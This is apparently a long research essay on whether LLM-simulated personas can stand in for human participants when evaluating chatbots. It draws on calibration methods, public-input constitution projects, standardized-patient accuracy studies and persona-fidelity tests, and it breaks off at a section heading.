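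Correction can work for subgroups when the sample covers them. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) used a small set of real answers to correct a simulated media survey and cut the error for combinations of sex and age by about 70%. Those are broad groups that any national survey reaches. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds that no single sample size is enough in every case, because the number of people required depends on factors including the subgroup, the response rate and how much answers vary.

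Recruitment can also bias the correction. If only the healthier patients agree to take part, the correction moves the personas towards the views of healthier patients. Researchers can reweight the sample, and Hou and Wang show that this removes the bias if the researchers have correctly modelled either who takes part or how people answer. But reweighting also requires that patients with matching descriptions would give the same answers on average, whether or not they take part. A widow too exhausted to complete a survey may feel differently about dialysis from a woman of the same age and faith who has the energy for one.

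### What persona studies report

A developer must decide whom the personas represent before drawing a calibration sample. Researchers skipped this step in many of the 63 papers that Batzner and colleagues reviewed. The researchers also commonly failed to compare results across social groups, even though a good average can hide large errors for some groups.

In 60% of the papers, the interaction was entirely constructed and unlikely to resemble real use. For instance, researchers turned survey answers into a prompt beginning "Suppose there is a person who is politically liberal". Few users introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. The widow would probably just ask about dialysis and might mention her church halfway through.

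The review covers papers published at leading AI conferences between January 2023 and April 2025 with "persona" in the title or abstract. It leaves out newer work and much of social science, including the sociology journal that published Broska and colleagues' method, so it is better evidence of common practice in AI research than of the best available practice.

Batzner and colleagues turned their findings into a six-part checklist. One part covers ecological validity, which is how closely an experiment resembles real-world conditions.

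| Part of the checklist | What researchers should report | In the end-of-life test |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The task, the capability under test and the domain | Advice on stopping dialysis, not helpfulness in general |
| Population | Whom the personas represent, and by which attributes | Religious dialysis patients over 75 in a named country |
| Data source | Where the personas came from and how researchers built or changed them | Patient interviews, or details that a model made up |
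| Ecological validity | Whether the personas reflect the real mix of users, rest on evidence and interact as users do | Whether patients ask such questions in such words |
| Reproducibility | Code, documentation and the complete set of personas | Every persona, not a few attractive examples |
| Generalisability | Comparisons with other methods and across groups, plus funding, ethics, limitations and the authors' own standpoint | Separate results for religious and secular patients, and who paid for the test |

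The checklist mainly improves disclosure. Researchers could answer every question honestly without measuring how much their personas' answers differ from real people's. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, comes closer to requesting that measurement. A large panel of experts voted on its 14 items, which include how humans validated the model's output. Medical educators also check the actors who play patients, but against a script rather than real patients.

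### Objections from both sides

Supporters of replacing people with personas can object that the correction brings back the slow, expensive panel the developer wanted to avoid. If 200 patients must rate each new version of the chatbot, 40 versions require 8,000 ratings. They can add that a developer can choose between two versions without knowing their true approval rates. If personas overstate both rates by 13 points, the difference between them is still correct.

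When personas are used to compare two versions, the error in the comparison is the difference between their errors on each version, so the errors cancel if they are equal. Whether they are equal depends on how real people would rate the versions. If one version is longer and personas favour length more than patients do, the comparison will be biased towards the longer version. The developer can check for this by having patients and personas rate the same few versions, then use personas to screen the rest and patients to judge the finalists. Hullman and colleagues call this sequence "simulate-then-validate".

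Cost is also a weaker objection than it looks, because most of the budget in a good design still goes to human responses. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) plan an experiment with a budget of $5,000, where a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. They use invented data in which the predictions closely track human answers. Their software recommends 970 people and predictions for 7,500 further cases, so 97% of the money goes to human responses. The result is about as precise as one from 1,900 people alone.

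Hullman and colleagues raise a sceptical objection: a researcher who has enough people to measure the personas' error may not need the personas. This is often true. At a correlation of 0.2, recruiting eight more patients is simpler than building 10,000 personas and explaining the statistics. They reply that modest gains can still be worthwhile where the stakes are high and the budget is tight, and give health interventions as an example. Dialysis patients near the end of life are a plausible case, because each additional participant is hard to find and the interview is a burden. But the personas' answers would have to correlate with the patients' answers much more strongly than 0.2.

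Those who think personas cannot speak for stakeholders also object that calibration corrects a number after the developer has decided what it measures, and a higher correlation would not change that. Defenders of correction can reply that real patients determine the level of approval, because the personas' own level cancels out of the formula, so 10,000 personas cannot outweigh 200 people. This is a real safeguard, and PERSONA, whose preference labels came from GPT-4, lacks it. But it covers only the questions the developer chose to ask. Some of the 200 patients may think that no chatbot should advise anyone on stopping dialysis, and they cannot say so by rating the chatbot's answer.

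## The case that personas cannot speak for stakeholders

On the representation view, asking people does more than collect their answers, so even a developer that could predict every dialysis patient's rating of its chatbot without error could not use the predictions in place of the patients. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) sets out this view after reviewing 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, of which 13 were papers or technical reports and three were commercial products. Speed or scale was a stated reason in 14 of the proposals, lower costs in eight, more diverse data in eight, and protecting participants from harm in six.

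Agnew and colleagues list practical faults in the models, such as invented facts and trouble reproducing the opinions of older, religious and widowed people. They accept that technical progress may fix these, but their main objections concern power and understanding, which they think no improvement in the models can provide.

### Power over the decision

Agnew and colleagues start from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on public planning, which argued that real participation gives power to people who lacked it. A patient on a human panel can withhold her answers, walk out, or tell a regulator that the chatbot is pressing people to stop treatment. A persona might predict her complaint word for word, but the developer could ignore it without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

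Ratings predicted by personas can inform decisions about how a chatbot should behave, but they give patients no part in making those decisions. Somebody has to decide what the chatbot should do when respecting a patient's faith conflicts with telling her the medical odds plainly, and how many offended patients are too many. The best reply is that an evaluation measures opinions, as a poll does, and people who answer polls aren't expected to set government policy. That reply holds when the developer only needs to know whether religious patients find an answer respectful, because a correct prediction is then as useful as the patients' own ratings.

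Many human panels also give patients no say in decisions. The 200 patients in a calibration sample only rate an answer. Agnew and colleagues criticise this sort of participation too, because people can be involved in a process without having power over it. The argument from power therefore counts against personas only when the alternative is a panel that can change decisions.

### What changed when companies asked people

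In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) let members of the public write principles for a model. They used Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

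The researchers did not simply take the most popular statements. They sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern and multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement backed by 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller would have about 72% support overall but score only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed just over 85% in each.

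About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well at language and mathematics. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of Americans, probably because it more often declined to give opinions. The participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that followed their wishes resembled them less. A persona that reproduces a patient's opinions may likewise be a poor guide to how she wants a chatbot to treat her.

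Anthropic later added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This changed a commercial product, although Anthropic chose the principle.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) drew on a more geographically diverse group, though not a larger one. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

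Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants were more willing than OpenAI to allow tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults, but the company adopted neither preference. OpenAI notes that people judged single answers without weighing wider risks, such as mass political persuasion. This is a fair reason for caution, but it means that participants supplied evidence for decisions that OpenAI made. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

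In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), with about 15,000 criteria that the 2025 participants had rated or written themselves, covering 986 prompts. In a follow-up, 685 of those participants and 297 new ones ranked fresh answers. The answer that scored higher on the criteria won slightly more than 60% of the comparisons. A shortened version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the shortened version omits both the full list's request for relevant Islamic context and its request for no religious commentary unless the user wants it.

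CIP has continued with a series of surveys called Global Dialogues. In May 2026, it reported on its blog that it had asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what they want. It also runs Weval, which turns such wishes into tests of AI systems (CIP, *Democracy and AI*, 2025). Together, the surveys and Weval give the public some influence over what an evaluation measures, which a persona panel does not.

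### Real panels leave people out

Defenders of personas can point to the people missing from these exercises. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without the filter had produced poor data. That filter might well exclude an 82-year-old widow. OpenAI required participants to read English, which would exclude many of the world's dialysis patients.

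*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus reduces this problem, but only for groups large enough to show up in the voting. If 20 of the 1,002 participants had been dialysis patients and all 20 had rejected a principle, its score would hardly have changed. A developer can at least build a persona of the widow and find out what it objects to.

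Agnew and colleagues answer that simulating marginalised people to make up for their absence devalues their experience further. This is convincing when the personas take money or attention from recruiting real people, but less so when a developer uses personas to discover that religious patients may have a distinct complaint, and then looks for real patients. The exclusions in both exercises came from choices about recruitment. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching material and more time for communities with little experience of AI.

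### Objecting to the question

A patient who objects to the test itself needs some way to say so. Collective Constitutional AI came closest to providing one, since participants could write their own statements. But the organisers removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution cannot give a model the means to report it. This was technically sensible, but the person who wrote the statement may have been describing the kind of system they wanted, and Anthropic could have built it some other way. In CoVal, participants could write criteria for a good answer, but no other participant saw or rated them.

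A developer can give personas a comment box too, and an accurate persona would use it to make the patient's objection. For someone who accepts the representation view, this is the best use of personas. The developer could run a thousand of them, collect every complaint about the test itself, and take the list to a small panel of patients before writing the final questions. The patients can add any complaints the personas missed. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) also accepts models as a complement to participants, but not as a replacement.

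A patient and her persona differ in what they do after the developer reads their comments. If the developer doesn't answer her objection, the patient can repeat it, find others who agree, and refuse to continue, while the persona will go on to answer the next question.

### Preferences that form along the way

Accurate prediction also requires the widow to have a settled answer, and she may not have one until she has talked to her family and her priest. A persona could match her first reaction exactly and still be wrong about what she later concludes.

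Some public consultations aim to produce the opinions people reach after considering an issue. A forum run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gave nationally representative samples of Americans and Indians vetted briefing materials and live sessions with experts, in order to learn their informed views on how AI agents should behave. Personas that predicted what the participants thought on arrival would not provide those informed views. Researchers could try to train personas on opinions from the end of such forums, but they would have to keep holding forums to get the data, and the people simulated would not have had the chance to think the matter over.

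The reply is that ordinary surveys also record first reactions, and researchers still find them useful. Personas can therefore replace a ten-minute questionnaire with little loss in this respect, but they would not serve most of the purpose of a deliberation.

### Why taking part can produce too much trust

If personas cannot represent people without their involvement, an obvious remedy is to let people help build their own personas. Michael Fell of University College London tried this in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*. He chose home energy, a subject few people have settled views on, and recruited 12 UK adults of varied ages, incomes and experience with AI.

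Each participant first completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of them. In an interview scheduled for an hour, participants corrected the description, responded to three energy scenarios and then read their agent's responses. When the agent's responses differed badly from the participant's, the system used the participant's explanation to update the description, and the agent responded again. Participants and agents then separately answered a survey with new scenarios.

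Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. On the new scenarios, however, agreement between people and their agents about which side to take ranged from complete to almost none. Unlike the people, who sometimes chose neither side, the agents always chose one, and they were more likely to give "strong" answers. The agents also resembled one another more than the people did. In one scenario, electric cars would charge more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the grid.

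Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. Participants saw their agents' mistakes corrected, so most left the interview having seen good answers, with no sign of how the agent would do on other subjects. They may have taken general statements as personal ones, as people do with horoscopes (the Barnum effect). They had also helped to make the agent and wanted it to succeed. Some agents also gave answers that their owners would have liked to give. One participant favoured a condition on cheaper tariffs partly because it would discourage people from watching television all day. The agent mentioned the hardship the condition might cause, and the participant decided that the agent had captured "everything that I would want".

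The agent was not clearly wrong in that case, because it may have helped the participant reach a better view. The study was also small, used one model and had no comparison group of people who did not help build their agents, so it cannot show that participation caused the trust. But it gives good reason not to treat a person's approval of her persona as proof that it represents her. Each participant saw only one agent, and the lean towards the grid's interests was visible only to someone comparing all 12. Agnew and colleagues propose that participants supervise their substitutes. For this to work, participants would need to see how the whole panel answers questions that were not used to build it.

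### Consent to being represented

It is generally a weak objection that nobody asked elderly churchgoers whether a model could answer in their name. A pollster does not need permission from churchgoers as a class to report that most of them oppose something, and a developer who uses personas to estimate how common an opinion is makes the same kind of claim.

Consent matters more when the persona is built from one person's interview. Fell's participants told him about health conditions, political affiliations and, in at least one case, homelessness, and wanted their agents to have this information. Most were comfortable with academics, companies and government using their agents later. They generally preferred to give broad permission, be told about each use and be able to opt out, but they disagreed about whether they should be paid. So people will agree to be represented, on terms that a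 developer could meet. However, these 12 participants had volunteered for research on energy and AI, and most trusted their agents more than the results justified, so their consent was based partly on a mistaken idea of what the agents would say.

### Thinking one has listened

In a persona panel's transcripts, a character with a name and a family might describe her fears about dialysis. A manager who has read forty such transcripts may feel that the company has heard from patients and cut the budget for meeting real ones. Agnew and colleagues call this artificial inclusion. They argue from principle and did not study an organisation where it happened. A company can also ignore real people while advertising that it consulted them. Clearly labelling persona results as predictions would remove some of the danger.

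They have another argument, about what researchers learn from meeting people. Suppose an alien enters a laboratory and presses 2 on a seven-point scale for comparing two websites. The researcher cannot count this as a preference for the first site, because she has no reason to think the alien meant by it what she would have meant. She can interpret a person's rating because she can imagine trading places with them. This objection would be weaker if personas predicted patients' ratings perfectly, since a persona's 2 would then reliably indicate that a patient would choose 2, whatever process produced it. But the developer would still have no patient to question when a rating made no sense.

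Agnew and colleagues would allow substitutes if participants help set the agenda from the start and keep the power to object and seek redress. They also acknowledge that some people may want to give up their role, and say developers should ask them whether they do. A patient who spends three days a week on dialysis might be glad to let a persona take the survey.

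## How accurately trained actors keep to a patient's script

A role-player can stand in for a patient only if they portray the patient described in the script. An actor who forgets to mention the chest pain in the script is portraying a different patient. Accuracy to the script is easier to measure than resemblance to real patients because evaluators can check the actor's answers against the script.

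### Scoring 839 encounters

Until the late 1980s, medical schools largely assumed that trained actors would present a case correctly and consistently. *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence* (Tamblyn, 1989) tested this assumption during examinations for final-year medical students. In 1987, the University of Manitoba and Southern Illinois University used the same cases but trained their actors separately. The study continued at Manitoba alone in 1988. In total, raters scored 839 videotaped encounters covering 27 cases and almost 90 actors.

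For each case, a member of the medical faculty listed the essential features of the real patient on whom it was based. The lists ranged from 7 features, for a patient with a severe allergic reaction, to 31, for a woman whom hospitals had repeatedly admitted with unexplained jaundice. Each feature belonged to the patient's history, physical signs or affect, meaning the emotion that the patient shows. A rater watched the tape and marked every feature as correct, incorrect or impossible to score, usually because the student had never asked about it. The score was:

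accuracy = 100 × correct features / (all features − features impossible to score)

Suppose a list has 20 features, the student never raises six of them, and the actor gets 13 of the other 14 right. The actor's accuracy is 13/14, or 93%. Excluding features that students don't raise avoids blaming actors for students' omissions, but it left about a third of the features unscored. In the case of a woman with headaches whose husband abused her, students did not ask about more than half of the features, so the actors' accuracy on those features is unknown.

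The raters were graduate students, who gave actors the benefit of the doubt when an answer was ambiguous. When they scored the same tapes twice, their judgements of whether an answer was correct matched at least 95% of the time. However, only one rater scored the tapes for each case, so Tamblyn could not check whether different raters would have agreed.

Average accuracy was 90.2% in 1987 and 93.4% in 1988. But Tamblyn and colleagues reported in a 1991 journal article from this work that eleven actors averaged below 80%, and that accuracy in single encounters fell as low as 30%.

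The two publications give slightly different counts of actors with perfect scores. The thesis abstract gives 13 of 89, which matches its tables (seven in 1987 and six in 1988). The article gives 15 of 88, and it is unclear why. The difference matters little, because several of the perfect scores come from only two or three encounters. On either count, more than four in five actors made at least one mistake.

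Some cases were much harder to play than others. In 1987, average accuracy ranged from 72% for a patient with a sore throat to almost 100% for the parent of a child who had had a convulsion. Accuracy also varied between actors playing the same patient. At Southern Illinois, one trainer prepared two actors together to play a patient with nerve damage from diabetes, and one averaged 95% and the other 74%.

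Across all the cases in 1987, the choice of actor mattered more than the choice of university. Actors trained together by the same person differed by 6.2 points on average, while actors who learned the same case at different universities differed by 5.5. Southern Illinois had ten years' experience with the method and Manitoba had none, yet their averages were only about 2.5 points apart.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

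Tamblyn called an error systematic if the actor got a feature wrong in every encounter where a rater could score it, and random if the actor got it wrong in only some of them. An actor who makes only systematic errors is perfectly standardized, but presents every student with the same inaccurate version of the patient. Of the 49 actors in 1987, six made only systematic errors, 19 made only random errors, 17 made both kinds, and seven made none.

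About a third of the errors in 1987 were systematic (38 of 116), and the rest were random. The summary of that thesis chapter gives 40% and 60%, but 40% matches the figure for Manitoba alone. At Southern Illinois, only 22% were systematic. Tamblyn attributes systematic errors mainly to faulty training, which fits Manitoba's lack of experience. The classification is rough, though, because an actor filmed only twice could easily make the same error both times by chance.

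Average accuracy can hide the harm that systematic errors do. Suppose two actors each visit 100 doctors, playing a patient with 20 scripted features, including chest pain that comes on with exertion. Of the doctors who hear about the exertion, 80% make the correct referral, compared with 30% of those who don't. For simplicity, assume no other feature affects the referral.

The first actor gets 19 of the 20 features right on every visit but always makes the same mistake, saying that the pain comes after meals. The second actor also makes one mistake per visit but spreads the mistakes evenly across the features, so each feature is wrong on five visits out of 100.

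| | Always wrong about exertion | Errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Script accuracy | 19/20 = 95% | 19/20 = 95% |
| Expected correct referrals | 30% | 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30% = 77.5% |
| Distance from the true 80% | 50 points | 2.5 points |

The two actors have the same script accuracy, but the first causes 20 times as much error in the study's result. Sending the first actor to another thousand doctors would not reduce that error. If the second actor's other mistakes did affect referrals, some would make the case easier and some harder, so they would partly cancel out. As with personas, errors distort results most when they differ between the groups being compared. If the first actor saw only rural doctors and the second only urban ones, the urban doctors would appear 47.5 points better even if both groups were equally good.

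In the end-of-life test, too, a persona could score 95% by presenting 19 of the widow's 20 features correctly and leaving out only her faith. The developer would then learn nothing about how the chatbot treats religious patients.

Something similar may have happened in Manitoba's case of a severe allergic reaction. The two actors averaged 95% and 99% accuracy, but the less accurate one made errors on three of the seven features. Students who met that actor scored about 17 points lower on collecting information. With only 20 filmed encounters, the difference could also be due to chance.

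Across all the cases, however, Tamblyn found that students tended to score higher with less accurate actors. Each extra point of accuracy went with a drop of 0.3 points in students' scores for deciding how to treat the patient and about 0.1 points in their scores for interpersonal skills. Accuracy had no relation to diagnosis scores, and its relation to overall scores was too weak to rule out chance.

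One possible explanation is that the actors also marked the students, and the less accurate actors may have marked more generously. When actors marked the same videotapes, those with accuracy below 80% gave an average of 69.6%, compared with 66.1% from those with accuracy of at least 95%. That difference could be due to chance too, and generous marking by actors cannot explain the scores for treatment, which doctors awarded.

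Pooling different cases could also explain why high accuracy went with low scores. If some cases were easy to act but hard to treat, the two would occur together even though neither caused the other. Within individual cases, Tamblyn found almost no relation that remained after correcting for the number of comparisons. An actor's overall accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether students' marks were too high or too low. A mistake can hide the answer or give it away, and an accuracy percentage counts both as errors.

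### Words, faces and bodies

Actors presented the facts of a patient's history more accurately than emotions or physical signs. In Manitoba in 1988, accuracy was 93.5% for history, 89.5% for emotions and 79.4% for physical signs. The pattern was similar in 1987, but that year's evidence is thin because only 14 of the 250 features were emotions and only eight were physical signs. Doctors who write cases tend to choose ones that healthy people can play.

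Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, deliberately chose cases that depended on expression and tone of voice. They filmed four stations of an examination in Alberta, Canada, for doctors trained abroad. Four actors played each patient in parallel, and two more played one of the patients at another site. Two doctors scored six encounters for each actor, and a third settled their disagreements.

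The actors' words did not differ significantly on most individual items, but their facial expressions did. In a station about a father's memory loss, three of the four actors playing the daughter had suitable expressions in almost every encounter, while the fourth had them in none. In the other three stations, the doctors' overall ratings of verbal performance also differed between actors. Camera angles sometimes made faces and gestures hard to judge.

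In the emergency station, the actors played a woman with an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. The script called for a swollen abdomen, which one of the six actors portrayed every time and the other five almost never did. That actor also described the presenting complaint to all six of her candidates before they asked, which none of the others did. Her candidates probably faced an easier test. The problem does not show in Baig and colleagues' total scores, because they count unprompted information as accuracy even though the script treated it as a mistake.

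The scripts in Tamblyn's study also did not specify what actors should volunteer and what they should withhold until asked. In a case of occasional chest pain, two actors volunteered about 40% of the scored features, and a third volunteered 21%. Actors could therefore get a perfect accuracy score and still give students very different amounts of help.

Erby, Roter and Biesecker (2011), in *Examination of standardized patient performance*, measured how accurately actors presented scripted facts and also their manner. They randomly assigned each of 177 genetic counsellors to one of six actors, so differences between the actors were unlikely to come from the counsellors. The actors presented 91% of script items accurately in a case about pregnancy and 89% in a case about cancer. But the actors differed significantly from one another in accuracy, general communication style and some of the emotions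 they showed.

All six nevertheless received similarly high ratings for realism. An observer without the script may therefore not notice when a convincing performance departs from it. Erby and colleagues concluded that well-trained actors were consistent enough over time for a setting as demanding as genetic counselling, but they wanted training to pay more attention to consistency between actors.

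### Drift, training and the choice of actor

Actors also drifted more in how they used their bodies and faces than in what they said. On examination days in Manitoba, an actor might play the same patient up to ten times. Accuracy on the patient's history did not change with repetition, but accuracy on physical signs fell from 88% in the first three performances to 76% in the next three and 73% after that.

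Accuracy on affect was lowest at the start of the day, perhaps because some actors needed time to get into the role. It also fell from 93% in the first week after training to 86% in the second. These effects explained only 2% to 4% of the variation in accuracy on signs and affect. Baig and colleagues found no effect of time of day, but with six encounters per actor, their study could have missed a small one.

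Tamblyn also tried to work out in advance which actors would be accurate.

| Comparison in Manitoba, 1988 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Actor reported a good, or only a fair, understanding of the illness | 95%, 90% |
| Actor had one, two or three training sessions | 88%, 95%, 92% |
| Actor had, or had not, played a patient before | 94%, 93% |
| Trainer's confidence in the actor was above 75%, or lower | 94%, 93% |
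| Actor rated the encounter five out of five, or three to four | 89%, 94% |

Neither trainers' confidence nor actors' self-ratings helped identify weak performances. Actors who gave themselves top marks were less accurate than those who gave themselves middling ones. Tamblyn suggests that trainers added sessions for struggling actors or difficult cases, so the lower accuracy after three training sessions probably does not mean that the third session did harm.

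Before analysing the data, Tamblyn decided how much of the variation each group of factors would have to explain to be of practical use. The thresholds were 10% for factors known when choosing actors and cases, 20% for factors known by the end of training, and 30% for those that appeared during the examination. The groups actually explained 11.8%, 10.1% and 7.4%, so only the factors known at selection met their threshold.

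The change between years also suggests that selection matters. Manitoba's average rose from 89.1% in 1987 to 93.4% in 1988, but the 13 actors who worked in both years did not improve (94.6% and then 92.5%). The gain came from replacing other actors. Those who worked only in 1987 averaged 85.7%, while those who worked only in 1988 averaged 93.8%. Tamblyn attributes this to the trainer, who was new to the job in 1987 and had become better at choosing people.

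Training programmes in China also try to prevent errors through recruitment. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A qualitative exploration of quality assurance for standardized patient in China*, interviewed 23 people from 12 institutions. The institutions preferred actors without medical training, because people who have it tend to let clinical knowledge slip into the role. This is consistent with Tamblyn's finding about understanding, since an actor can understand one patient's illness without knowing how a doctor would diagnose it. Developers cannot easily choose a language model without medical knowledge, because general-purpose models learn medicine during training.

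### Checking a performance

Checking an actor's accuracy starts with a list of what the script requires, such as the case-specific checklists Tamblyn used. Someone other than the actor then scores the performance, preferably from a recording. Two people should score it separately, since a single rater may keep making the same mistake. The trainer tells the actor what went wrong and arranges more practice if necessary. In a long study, this has to happen while encounters are still under way, or researchers will discover a systematic error only after it has affected their results.

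Writing a checklist for every case takes time, so Swiss trainers developed a general one called FAIR OSCE. In an OSCE, or objective structured clinical examination, candidates move between stations and perform a different clinical task at each. The checklist has 20 items in four groups, covering the actor's introduction, delivery of information, portrayal and other matters. For each item, an observer chooses "do not agree" (−1), "agree" (+1), "completely agree" (+2) or "not applicable".

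*Simulated patients' role-portrayal in the clinical skills part* (Schnabel, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) analysed FAIR OSCE ratings of 1,803 encounters from the Swiss licensing examination between 2016 and 2021. Preparation for this examination is unusually thorough. Trainers from all five sites spend five days agreeing how to play the cases and film a model performance of each. Actors then have two training sessions of two hours each.

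Average ratings rose over the period, and observers chose "do not agree" no more than 5% of the time on any item. This is encouraging but weak evidence of accuracy. The year of the examination explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Most observers were rating actors whom they or their colleagues had trained, and nobody has reported how well observers agree when using the form. The form is also the same for every case, so it cannot list the particular facts on which a diagnosis depends.

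*Actor feedback and rigorous monitoring* (Abshire, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a much stricter procedure, used in the Simulated Communication with ICU Proxies (SCIP) trial in a scenario close to the end-of-life test. The trial tested whether intensive care doctors who first wrote down a patient's prognosis would be more likely to offer the family care focused on comfort. The fictional patient was an 81-year-old man with failing lungs and septic shock, whose risk of dying in hospital was 88%. Three actors took turns playing his daughter.

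The researchers based the medical records on a real patient's. They drew on transcripts of real family meetings to write 20 questions and statements that doctors were likely to use, along with the daughter's answers. The daughter was to be passive and unaware that her father might die, and she was never to challenge the doctor. If the doctor said her father was sick enough to die, she was to react with surprise and emotion, then ask a single question about what was most likely to happen.

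The actors read through the script with the researchers, rehearsed on video with a doctor who was not in the trial, and reviewed the recordings as a group. They repeated the rehearsal and review three times. Once the trial began, two doctors independently checked the video and transcript of every meeting against the script. Software compared their findings, and the doctors settled disagreements with the lead researcher and the study coordinator.

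The reviewers classed an error as major if it could have affected one of the trial's main outcomes. They recorded a minor error when one actor called herself the decision-maker, a term the daughter she was playing was not supposed to know, because the slip was unlikely to change what the doctor did. They recorded a major error when an actor said she didn't know what something meant, because the doctor might have responded by explaining the prognosis clearly, which was one of the behaviours the trial was measuring. Similarly, a persona that asked for explanations against its instructions could make a chatbot seem clearer than it is.

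Actors received feedback in three ways. A member of the research team watched each meeting live and commented immediately afterwards. The reviewers then sent a written report showing where each error occurred and what the actor should have said. Finally, all three actors met the researchers for an hour after the 9th, 32nd and 77th of the trial's 116 meetings. They discussed recent problems, changes to the script and how to handle questions it did not cover.

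The table gives the error rate in each period as a percentage of the rate before the first group session. Abshire and colleagues adjusted the figures for which actor was performing and for whether the doctor had said the patient might die, because saying so triggered the hardest part of the script.

| Period | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first group session | 100% | 100% |
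| After the first session | 39% | 25% |
| After the second | 19% | 21% |
| After the third | 16% | 12% |

Most of the fall in major errors came after the first group session. Abshire and colleagues could not show that the session caused it, because the trial had no comparison group without feedback and the actors were also gaining practice. Each additional performance was associated with a 5% lower error rate, and each actor improved fastest over the first 12 performances. The starting rate is also uncertain, since it comes from only nine meetings. The three actors still differed significantly over the whole trial, even though they shared a script, rehearsals and feedback.

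The results show that rehearsal alone was not enough. The actors were experienced, had passed two auditions and had rehearsed until the researchers were satisfied, but their error rate at the start of the trial was still several times its later level. The researchers found this only because they kept checking the actors after rehearsal.

Abshire and colleagues accept that many programmes cannot afford two dedicated reviewers. The Chinese institutions in Tong and colleagues' study vary widely even in how much training they give the people who play patients. One gives actors from the community at least 60 class hours. Another uses its own teaching staff as patients. It gives them the script, rehearses the case with them and approves them if nothing major goes wrong.

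## How well language models keep to an assigned persona

A language model processes the persona's description again for every reply, whereas an actor has to remember the script. Models should therefore get fewer facts about their character wrong than actors, and the evidence suggests that they do. They have more trouble keeping up a persona's manner than getting its facts right, especially in long conversations and in roles that conflict with their training.

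### Four hundred tests of style

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project built its 8.3 billion persona records. A record lists up to 1,290 traits, such as age bracket, risk tolerance and English proficiency. For synthetic records, software draws traits one at a time, based on those already set. For example, to set English proficiency, it starts with how common each level is in the whole population, adjusts the odds for the persona's first language and region, and rules out contradictions such as a native English speaker who knows no English.

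The public release has 999,847 records, of which 400,000 are synthetic and the rest draw on material from real people. More than half of that material comes from Wikipedia biographies, and nearly a fifth from a survey of programmers. Li and colleagues chose the synthetic records so that the whole release roughly matches the world's population on age, region, gender and urban or rural residence, but nothing ensures that it has the right share of other groups, such as churchgoers or dialysis patients.

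To check whether a model follows such a record, they chose ten traits that show up in a short task. Seven concern manner, including humour, politeness and long-windedness, and three concern how the persona writes computer code. For each trait, five personas had one extreme and five had the opposite, such as many comments in the code or none. They tested every trait in surveys, chatbot conversations, websites and desktop applications, for a total of 400 trials. Claude Opus 4.8 both played the personas and judged the trials, and it found that the persona had shown the assigned extreme in 366 of them (91.5%).

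A model that ignored the descriptions and always wrote politely would score 50% on this test, because it would pass with the five polite personas and fail with the five rude ones. The result also depends on which model plays the personas. When GPT-5.6-sol played them and Opus 4.8 still judged, only 317 trials succeeded (79%). No human checked the verdicts, although the judge had to quote the behaviour it relied on. The 91.5%, like GPT-4's 96% in PERSONA, may partly reflect a model agreeing with itself.

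The test measures only whether a persona follows its script. A persona described as long-winded passes if it rambles, even if real long-winded people ramble differently or about other things. Li and colleagues state that their results don't show that personas withhold information, push back or give up as people do. None of the ten traits is a value, so the test also doesn't show whether a persona would hold on to the widow's belief that stopping dialysis is a sin.

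A simpler check in the same project asked models to report their persona's age band. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in all 1,000 trials, but GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 were right only 16% to 17% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among six bands. Opus 4.8 followed much subtler instructions in the other test, so a fault in how the software passed on or matched the records seems more likely than a failure to play the persona. A developer who never asked the personas their age would not have noticed the problem.

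### Patients built from hospital records

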